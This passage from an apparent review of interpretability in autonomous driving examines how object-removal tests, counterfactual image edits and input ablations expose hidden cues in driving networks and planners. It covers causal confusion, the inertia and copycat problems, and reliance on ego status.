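Deleting objects one at a time, like masking regions one at a time, can miss objects that matter only together. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting behind two stationary cars, one in front of the other, and its planned speed is zero. The invented figures below show how each removal might change the plan.

| Removed | New planned speed | R |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer car | 1.5 m/s | 0.75 |
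| Farther car | 0 m/s | 0 |
| Both cars | 8 m/s | 4 |

The study counts both cars as irrelevant, although together they are the reason for waiting. If attention highlights the nearer car, the study therefore counts a correct highlight as false. The same problem can arise at a red light, because the planner would still have to wait for the light if the nearer car were removed. The reported precision may therefore be too low in queues, but the study doesn't provide a way to estimate by how much.

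Removing objects in pairs would find many of these cases, but a scene with 20 objects would need another 190 runs. Longer queues would require removing larger groups, though an experimenter could limit the search to objects close to the planned path.

An object's effects on other traffic also remain after it is deleted from a frozen scene. If an oncoming car has stopped for a pedestrian, deleting the pedestrian leaves the car standing still for no reason. PlanT 2.0 might still drive cautiously because of the stopped car, which would make the pedestrian look less relevant than they were. Removing the pedestrian several seconds earlier and letting the simulation continue would solve this, but the other traffic would then change too.

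The study's 80,000 scenes come from one planner in two simulated towns, and many probably show the same traffic a moment apart, so the evidence is narrower than the number suggests. The test is also open-loop. Even so, it is the most direct large-scale test of an attention map in driving, because it compares attention with the output of the same planner. The results give good reason to check before treating the most-attended object as the cause of a manoeuvre.

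### What PlanT 2.0 reacts to

In *PlanT 2.0*, the paper that introduced the planner, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) deleted and moved objects in its input, turned the ego vehicle and changed the speed limit. PlanT 2.0 drives well for a learned planner, with a driving score of 92.4 on the short routes of the Bench2Drive test, compared with 97.0 for its rule-based expert. The gap is much larger on longer routes, where the planner's normalized score is 28.6 and the expert's is 61.6.

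When a construction site was moved out of the ego vehicle's lane, either to the opposite lane or to the side of the road, PlanT 2.0 still planned to swerve as if the site were in its way. When the site stayed in the lane but the traffic cones behind the warning sign were removed, it planned to drive straight into the sign. The planner had evidently learned a fixed reaction to the cones that took too little account of where they stood.

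An attention map that highlighted the construction site would have looked sensible in all these scenes. Deleting the cones shows that they matter, but only moving them shows that the planner uses them badly. Like attention maps, removal tests can identify a cue without showing how the network uses it.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found another shortcut in scenes where an obstacle blocks the lane and oncoming traffic keeps the ego vehicle from going around it. They turned the ego vehicle by different angles and recorded the planned speed. In all four scenes, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the vehicle was turned by about 10 to 15 degrees, despite the oncoming traffic. The expert starts to turn only when the road is clear, so the planner had learned from the training data that a turned car is free to go.

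At 15 degrees, deleting an oncoming car would probably barely change PlanT 2.0's plan, so the car's relevance would be close to zero. That score would describe the model correctly, even though ignoring an oncoming car could endanger the passengers. A human annotator would almost certainly label the car as important, so an attention map that agreed more closely with the human labels would be less faithful to the model.

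The planner also learned to anticipate one of the simulator's scenarios, in which a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The planner slows down before the car moves, apparently because it recognizes the arrangement of parked cars. Gerstenecker and colleagues took one such scene and moved the ego vehicle closer. When the distance fell below 6 m, the planner stopped slowing down and planned to drive at 36 km/h, which would cause a collision. They explain that its training included no examples of the car pulling out so late. The 6 m figure comes from a single scene and may differ in others.

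Some cues in these experiments are not objects. In scenes with a pedestrian crossing the road, raising the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian. PlanT 2.0 does not receive its current speed as an input, and Gerstenecker and colleagues think it infers a higher speed, and so a longer braking distance, from the higher limit. Neither an attention map over objects nor a test that deletes them would reveal the speed limit's effect.

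### Removing objects from real video

Real video has no list of objects to delete, so *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2020) built a network that could ignore selected parts of an image. The network takes three frames covering about one second, along with a detector's boxes around vehicles and pedestrians. It predicts whether the human driver will go or stop, where "stop" includes yielding and swerving.

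The network's convolutional layers are partial convolutions, which skip masked pixels and compute their output from the remaining ones. Li and colleagues remove a pedestrian by masking them in every frame and deleting the matching box. They repeat this for each object and choose the object whose removal gives the highest confidence score for the prediction that the driver will go.

They also removed objects during training. When the driver had kept going, they deleted a random object and trained the network to predict that the driver would still go. They couldn't do the same when the driver had stopped, because they would have needed to know which object caused the stop. *DROID* (2021), an extended version of the work, redesigned the driving model but kept the driver's response as the only training signal.

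Li and colleagues compared the chosen objects with the ones people had labelled as the cause of each stop or swerve in the Honda Research Institute's recordings. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten increasingly strict thresholds for the overlap between the chosen and labelled boxes.

| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
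| Predicted human gaze | 16.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Most-attended object | 36.5% | 21.2% | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Pixel attention, then masking | 41.9% | 21.5% | 34.6% | 62.7% |
| Removal, without removal in training | 34.4% | 18.9% | 24.7% | 79.7% |
| Removal, with removal in training | 43.0% | 27.0% | 39.8% | 81.0% |

In the fourth method, Li and colleagues adapt Kim and Canny's filter to use detected objects instead of clusters of attention. It beats the plain object-attention method in every situation, especially in congestion. This suggests that even a rough test of cause and effect improves on attention alone, though the two methods also use different networks.

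The advantage of full removal depends heavily on whether the network was trained on scenes with objects removed. If it wasn't, full removal does worse than the masking filter in three of the four situations. A finished driving network normally wouldn't have had this training, and retraining it could change the cues it relies on.

As in the work on PlanT, the method is scored against a human standard, in this case labels of what made the driver stop. Removal instead identifies what makes the network predict a stop. If the network predicts a stop because of a shop sign, a method that correctly identifies the sign would score badly. The figures measure the network and the removal method together, so the low accuracy for pedestrians could come from either.

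Removing an object realistically is difficult. In one example, a driver has stopped for a group of pedestrians. Removing any one of them should make no difference because the others are still in the road, but whichever pedestrian Li and colleagues removed, the network became much more confident that the driver would go. They suspected that partial convolution was also weakening the features of the neighbouring pedestrians. The effect was smaller when they painted out each pedestrian by hand and used the network without partial convolution.

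The more realistic removal was more accurate, but it also made every pedestrian look less important. Someone who tested the pedestrians only one at a time could conclude that none of them had caused the driver to stop, as with the two cars in the queue.

### Editing an image until the decision changes

Removing objects can test only what is already in the scene. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that can also move objects, change their appearance or add new ones. The method searches for a small change to a driving image that reverses a network's decision.

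1. An encoder describes the image as 40 ellipses, or blobs. Each has a position, size, shape and angle, together with a list of numbers for its appearance. In a well-trained generator, each blob tends to match one element of the scene, such as a car or part of the road.
2. An image generator redraws the scene from the blobs, and the method adjusts them until the result closely resembles the original and produces similar features in the network under test.
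3. The method changes the blobs again to minimize this sum, then redraws the image:

decision error + λ × Σ_k (|φ_k − φ_k⁰| + |ψ_k − ψ_k⁰|)

The decision error is small when the network gives the opposite answer. The geometry and appearance of blob k are φ_k and ψ_k, and the superscript 0 marks their original values. A larger λ penalizes changes more strongly. Adding up absolute differences favours changing a few blobs over changing all of them slightly, which makes the result easier to interpret.

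Zemni and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that judge whether a car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The edited images reversed the decision in roughly 80 to 100 percent of cases, depending on λ and the decision. The edits showed that the distance to the car ahead and its brake lights both affected the decisions about going forward and stopping. Adding a continuous line to the road could change the decision about turning left.

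No heat map of the original image could highlight the line as a cue, because the line wasn't in that image. The edits also separate properties that a heat map combines. A bright patch on the car ahead could mean that the car's position matters or that its brake lights do. Zemni and colleagues can test each possibility by letting the search change only geometry or only appearance.

A successful edit shows one way to change the decision, not necessarily the reason for the original one. In one image, the car ahead appears to have its brake lights on, but the classifier doesn't predict "stop". Moving the car closer and making its brake lights clearer changes the prediction, and so does adding brake lights to a different vehicle. Zemni and colleagues found the second result unexpected and suggest investigating it further. The generator also redraws the whole image, so an engineer should check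 that nothing else important has changed.

They then tested whether people could learn from the edits. They trained a deliberately flawed classifier for right turns, in which a car on the left could also affect the output. Twenty participants saw images, the classifier's outputs and the edited images, while another 20 saw only the images and outputs. Both groups then predicted the classifier's outputs for new images and described what they had learned about it.

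| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned "left" in their description |
|---|---|---|
| With edited images | 70% | 65% |
| Without edited images | 52.5% | 0% |

The difference in predictions is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0028), and the difference in finding the flaw is large. The second difference is also better evidence than a comparison with human labels, because Zemni and colleagues planted the flaw themselves and so knew it was there. But the classifiers did not drive, and the control group received no explanation. A third group with saliency maps would have shown whether people need edited images to find such a flaw or can find it with a heat map.

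## Cues that a camera map cannot show

Many driving networks receive other inputs besides the current camera image, such as the car's speed, its recent path or several earlier frames. A map drawn over one image cannot show these inputs. Researchers have found such cues by withholding or altering inputs and measuring how the network then drives. When they computed no saliency or attention map, their results show that the network uses a hidden cue, but not that a particular map missed it.

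### A brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imaginary networks that learn from the same driver. Network A receives a picture of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded driving well, but on the road B brakes for pedestrians and A does not.

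In the recordings, the light was on in almost every frame when the driver was braking, so A learned to brake when the light is on. When A controls the car, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and A never starts to brake. This is causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the driver's action but doesn't cause it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the road hazard as a hidden common cause because it causes both the braking and the light.

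The brake light is part of the image, so a saliency map could expose the mistake in a frame where the light is on. A faithful map should highlight the light, and an engineer would probably find that suspicious. The frame just before a collision is less helpful because the light is off, so it may produce little activation and VisualBackProp could easily leave it dark. Masking the unlit light would probably change the network's output little too. A better test would be to edit the frame so the light appears lit and check whether the network brakes.

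If a network received the brake pedal's position as a number rather than through the camera image, no map over the image could highlight that input.

### More information, worse control

De Haan and colleagues used the car only as an example. They ran their experiments on MountainCar (a simple task in which a car has to climb a hill), a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. One network received the normal input, while another also received the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen.

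The extra information made the networks perform worse. Some needed many more demonstrations to match the networks without it, and others never matched them. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately, but scored lower when it played.

De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. Two networks with the same design received images of the scene from above, and one also received the car's past positions. The network with past positions had the lower prediction error on recordings (0.834 against 0.989), but when it drove, it covered 54 percent of the other network's distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

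Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs cause the expert's actions. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the expert's next action. The two causes gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the irrelevant input gave 0.654 bits, which is higher than the first cause. Once they took the previous state and action into account, all three gave less than 0.03 bits. They concluded that finding the causes requires an intervention, such as letting the network act.

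Their remedy works as follows:

1. Describe the input with n numbers. For the Atari games, a separate network compresses the screen into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one network, f(X ⊙ G, G), on random subsets of the input. X is the list of numbers, G is a list of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each number, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item.
3. Let the network act with one subset for a whole episode and record its total reward.
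4. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward from G, and use it to choose the next subset.
5. After enough episodes, keep the inputs that the model favours.

In MountainCar and the hopping task, this method found the correct inputs within tens of episodes. It also improved the scores in all three Atari games. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues replaced the inputs that the method had ruled out, then redrew the screen. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the number showing the previous action changed. The method had separated the relevant parts of the screen from an irrelevant one, which is what people want from a saliency map, but de Haan and colleagues did not compute a saliency map for comparison.

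*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the complexity of this remedy grows exponentially with the number of features. The linear model needs only one weight per input and a constant, even though thirty inputs have about a billion possible subsets. However, it assumes that each input affects the reward independently, which would be wrong for two lane markings if the network needs only one of them.

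A more serious problem is that step 3 lets networks drive with important inputs missing, which is acceptable only in a simulator. De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert what to do in selected situations. This avoids some of the risk but did not work in the Atari games.

### The inertia problem

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in a network driving in the CARLA simulator. The network receives a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. It needs the speed because a single image doesn't show whether the car should accelerate or brake to reach the right speed.

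At ten frames per second, a 30-second wait at a red light adds about 300 frames of waiting to the training data and only one in which the driver moves off. A network that learns to stay still whenever its speed is zero will be right on almost all of these frames, but when it controls the car, it may stop at a light and never start again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. Kim and Canny's steering network could not show it, partly because they excluded frames in which the car was nearly stationary.

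Codevilla and colleagues measured the inertia problem in closed-loop driving with their NoCrash benchmark, in which a run fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time. They attributed a timeout to inertia if the car had stood still, without trying to accelerate, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures grew as they added training data. The table shows results for a town and weather conditions that were absent from training.

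| Traffic | Training data | Successful runs | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 90.7% | 4.0% |
| None | 100 hours | 55.3% | 42.0% |
| Regular | 10 hours | 56.7% | 6.0% |
| Regular | 100 hours | 42.7% | 28.0% |

The empty town is the clearest case, because there were no vehicles or pedestrians to wait for. However, timeouts can have other causes, and more data did not always increase them. In the new town with familiar weather and no traffic, they fell from 12.7 to 7.7 percent. Codevilla and colleagues found that changing only the random training seed could make a network stop much more often, so chance may explain part of the difference.

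To reduce the problem, they trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. Both tasks share image layers, so these layers have to learn visual signs of speed, such as free space ahead, and the network needs the speed input less. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent without traffic, from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic, and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

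Codevilla and colleagues published activation maps showing that a deeper network responded more selectively to traffic lights than a shallower one. But these maps cover only the image layers. The car's speed passes through separate layers and joins the image features later, so VisualBackProp would produce the same map for the same image at 0 and at 10 m/s, even if the network kept the car still in one case and accelerated it in the other.

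The map for a stuck car could easily look reassuring. It might highlight the green light even though the network is staying still because the car's speed is zero. If another car is in front, a highlight on that car would look like a good reason to wait, and PlanT 2.0's attention usually falls there. Responding to traffic lights also didn't guarantee obeying them. The deeper network trained on 100 hours of data still committed violations at 27 percent of lights in familiar conditions and at 78 percent in the new town and weather.

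Inertia has causes other than the speed input. *TransFuser* (2022) describes a network that doesn't receive speed but still tends to stay stopped for too long. Adding a rule that makes the car creep forward significantly increased the share of each route it completed. The paper suggests that an imbalance in the training data may be a key cause. However, adding speed as an input sharply lowered the driving score, and the creeping rule did not restore it.

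### Copying the previous action

A network that receives several frames can work out its own speed, and often its previous action, from how the view changes. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe the copycat problem, in which the network learns to repeat the previous action. They expect it when the expert's actions change little from one moment to the next and the input reveals the previous action.

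Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car at a traffic light, but their experiments used six simulated control tasks, most of them with walking or running bodies. The networks received joint positions at two successive moments, from which they could infer movement. The researchers then tested how well the last nine actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the imitator's next action was more predictable than the expert's. For the hopping robot, the prediction error for the imitator was an eighth of the error for the expert.

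This alone does not prove copying. Training on squared error averages out random variation in an expert's actions, so an imitator may be smoother without copying. In a more convincing test, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to recover the hopping robot's previous action from the imitator's internal features. Its error was 0.38 thousandths, compared with 5.00 thousandths when it had only the current action. The features evidently contained much more information about the previous action than the current action did.

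Wen and colleagues then trained the imitator against an opponent network. They trained the opponent to recover the previous action from the imitator's features and the current action, and the imitator to make this difficult. Combined with a limit on how much information the features could carry, this training raised the hopping robot's reward from 293 to 1,086, although prediction error on recordings also rose. The result supports the view that copying had been harmful. But the study includes no driving experiment or saliency map, and Wen and colleagues say that the improvement with image inputs was not yet significant.

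In a camera network, the corresponding cue is motion between frames. Suppose a lane marking is ten pixels lower in the current frame than in the previous one. This shift indicates that the car is moving forward, and a copycat may keep accelerating because of it. A map of the current frame could highlight the marking, but an engineer would probably conclude that the network was using it to stay in its lane. Mapping each frame separately would not solve this, because neither frame shows the shift on its own.

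A simple test would be to replace the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appears to be standing still. On a clear road with a green light, the car should still drive on. If the network stops accelerating, it is relying on apparent motion.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, took the problem to CARLA, using a network that receives the current frame and six earlier ones. They explain why training can favour copying. Let ε be the share of frames in which the expert's action changes unpredictably, and suppose that copying produces an error of 1 in those frames and no error elsewhere. Training will prefer copying to a good driving policy if:

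mean squared error of the good policy > ε

With one such change in 300 frames, ε is about 0.0033. A good driver that makes small errors throughout, with a mean squared error of 0.01, therefore scores worse than a copycat that never starts moving. To fix this, Wen and colleagues give more weight to the frames that are hard to predict from past actions. If the frame in which the light turns green counts ten times, the copycat's average error rises to 10/309, or about 0.032. The good driver's error stays at about 0.01 if its errors are spread evenly, so it now scores better than the copycat.

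They also plotted an ordinary network's errors along a recorded drive, and the errors closely matched those of a pure copycat. The match supports their explanation, though sudden changes may be hard for any network to predict. Tampuu and colleagues report that Hawke and colleagues used a related remedy, balancing the training data by steering angle and speed. This could give stationary frames less weight, but it would not separate the moment a light turns green from the wait before it.

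Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried to design a network that would not simply repeat previous actions, in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*. They describe a car that sees a pedestrian only at close range. The expert brakes at once, while a network that repeats previous actions brakes late or not at all.

In Chuang and colleagues' network, a separate memory module receives the earlier frames and learns to predict the change in the expert's action rather than the action itself. A second module combines the memory module's features with the current frame to drive. The previous action is a poor guide to the next change, so training does little to make the memory module store it. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that all information about the previous action is removed, but they report better driving in CARLA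 than with earlier methods. A map of the current frame would still not show what the memory module contributed.

### Planners with blank cameras

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* examined a similar dependence in planners that use several cameras. "Ego status" means the car's own motion, including its speed, acceleration and yaw angle. The study's Ego-MLP is a small network that receives only these values and a driving command, with no camera images.

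On the nuScenes recordings, Ego-MLP's planned positions were on average 0.35 m from the human driver's. The planners VAD and UniAD had average errors of 0.37 and 0.46 m with both cameras and ego status, and 1.25 and 1.03 m without ego status. One reason is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9 percent of the data, so continuing as before is usually a good prediction.

The study then altered the inputs of a trained VAD planner. The last column below gives the share of plans that cross the road's edge, a measure the study introduced.

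| Input to VAD | Mean error | Predicted collisions | Plans that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Rain added to the images | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% |
| All images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed increased by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |

Blanking every camera added only 9 cm to VAD's average error, although VAD could no longer detect any objects. Changing the speed input had a far larger effect, but the two tests are not quite comparable. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 30 m in three seconds, so any planner that uses its speed will be badly wrong if it is given half the true value. Blanking the cameras is better evidence that VAD relied little on them.

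VAD did not ignore the camera images entirely, however. Without them, the rate of predicted collisions rose by almost two-thirds and the rate of road-edge crossings by half. The images probably mattered most in a small number of difficult scenes, which had little effect on the average error. A map of one of those scenes could be faithful even though the planner hardly used the cameras elsewhere.

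Removing the speed from a planner can also require changes to more than one part of the network. VAD and UniAD first combine their camera images into a grid of features that represents the scene from above, and ego status can enter at this step too. Removing ego status from VAD's planning module alone raised the average error to 0.72 m, and removing it from the grid as well raised the error to 1.25 m. A map drawn over such a grid may therefore contain information about the car's motion that did not come from the cameras.

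The study compared feature maps from two versions of its own simple planner, though it computed no saliency maps. Without ego status, the strongest activations were usually ahead of the car, while with it they were mostly close to the car and often behind it. The study suggests that the planner with ego status had almost no need to learn from the images. A map can thus give an indirect warning of a hidden cue by highlighting places that make little sense for driving. But the comparison rests on a few examples judged by eye, and nobody could have identified speed as the cue from the maps alone.

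Some later planners, such as PlanT 2.0, deal with this dependence by leaving out the car's speed as an input. Some researchers have instead moved to closed-loop tests, where the planner can't rely on a human driver to have chosen a sensible speed. Missing images can matter more in these tests, as He and colleagues found with Impromptu-VLA.

### Answers without images

Vision-language models can have the same problem when they answer questions about driving. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench to test how far such answers depend on the images. It has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions covering perception, prediction, planning and explanation. Its 17 settings include normal images, damaged images and text with no image.

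*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) notes that models often give plausible answers that the images don't properly support. In one set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, the correct answer is "going straight" about 78.6 percent of the time, so a model that always gives this answer will be right that often without using the images.

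A model that scores well without images may still use them when it has them. It might answer "going straight" only when the images are missing. Measuring accuracy separately on the 21.4 percent of questions with other answers would give a clearer result, because a model that always answered "going straight" would score zero on them.

DriveBench scores a model's answers, but not its attention maps or its driving. An attention map could highlight the road even when the model chose its answer from the wording of the question, but DriveBench doesn't test this directly. The 2026 tests of Impromptu-VLA by He and colleagues come closer to testing it, because they measure driving.

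### Adding speed and history to a map

Saliency methods can also cover inputs other than images. A gradient-based method can compute the effect of a speed input as easily as that of a pixel, and a display could show the result as a bar beside the camera image. If a transformer receives speed or past motion as separate tokens, its attention weights can cover those too.

This is a good reply, but the inertia problem shows that the choice of method matters. Suppose a network computes its throttle as:

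throttle = 0.1 × v + 0.2 × g

Here v is the speed in m/s, and g is 1 if the light is green and 0 if it is red. When the car is stationary at a green light, the throttle is 0.2. If the car needs a throttle of 0.3 to start moving, it stays still. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the light a contribution of 0.2 and the speed a contribution of 0 × 0.1 = 0. The bar for speed would be empty, even though the throttle would be 0.7 if the car were already travelling at 5 m/s.

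The plain gradient, 0.1 per m/s, does show that speed matters, and so does a comparison with a normal driving speed. Relative to 5 m/s, the speed input contributes (0 − 5) × 0.1 = −0.5, which correctly shows that being stationary reduces the throttle. The size of the bar depends on the reference speed, so the display should include that speed.

One way to test whether a model relies on past motion is to block its attention to that input, as CausalDriveBench does. This can show that the input matters, but not which part of it. An engineer could then change the past speeds and positions separately, keeping each history physically possible, to find out which the model uses.
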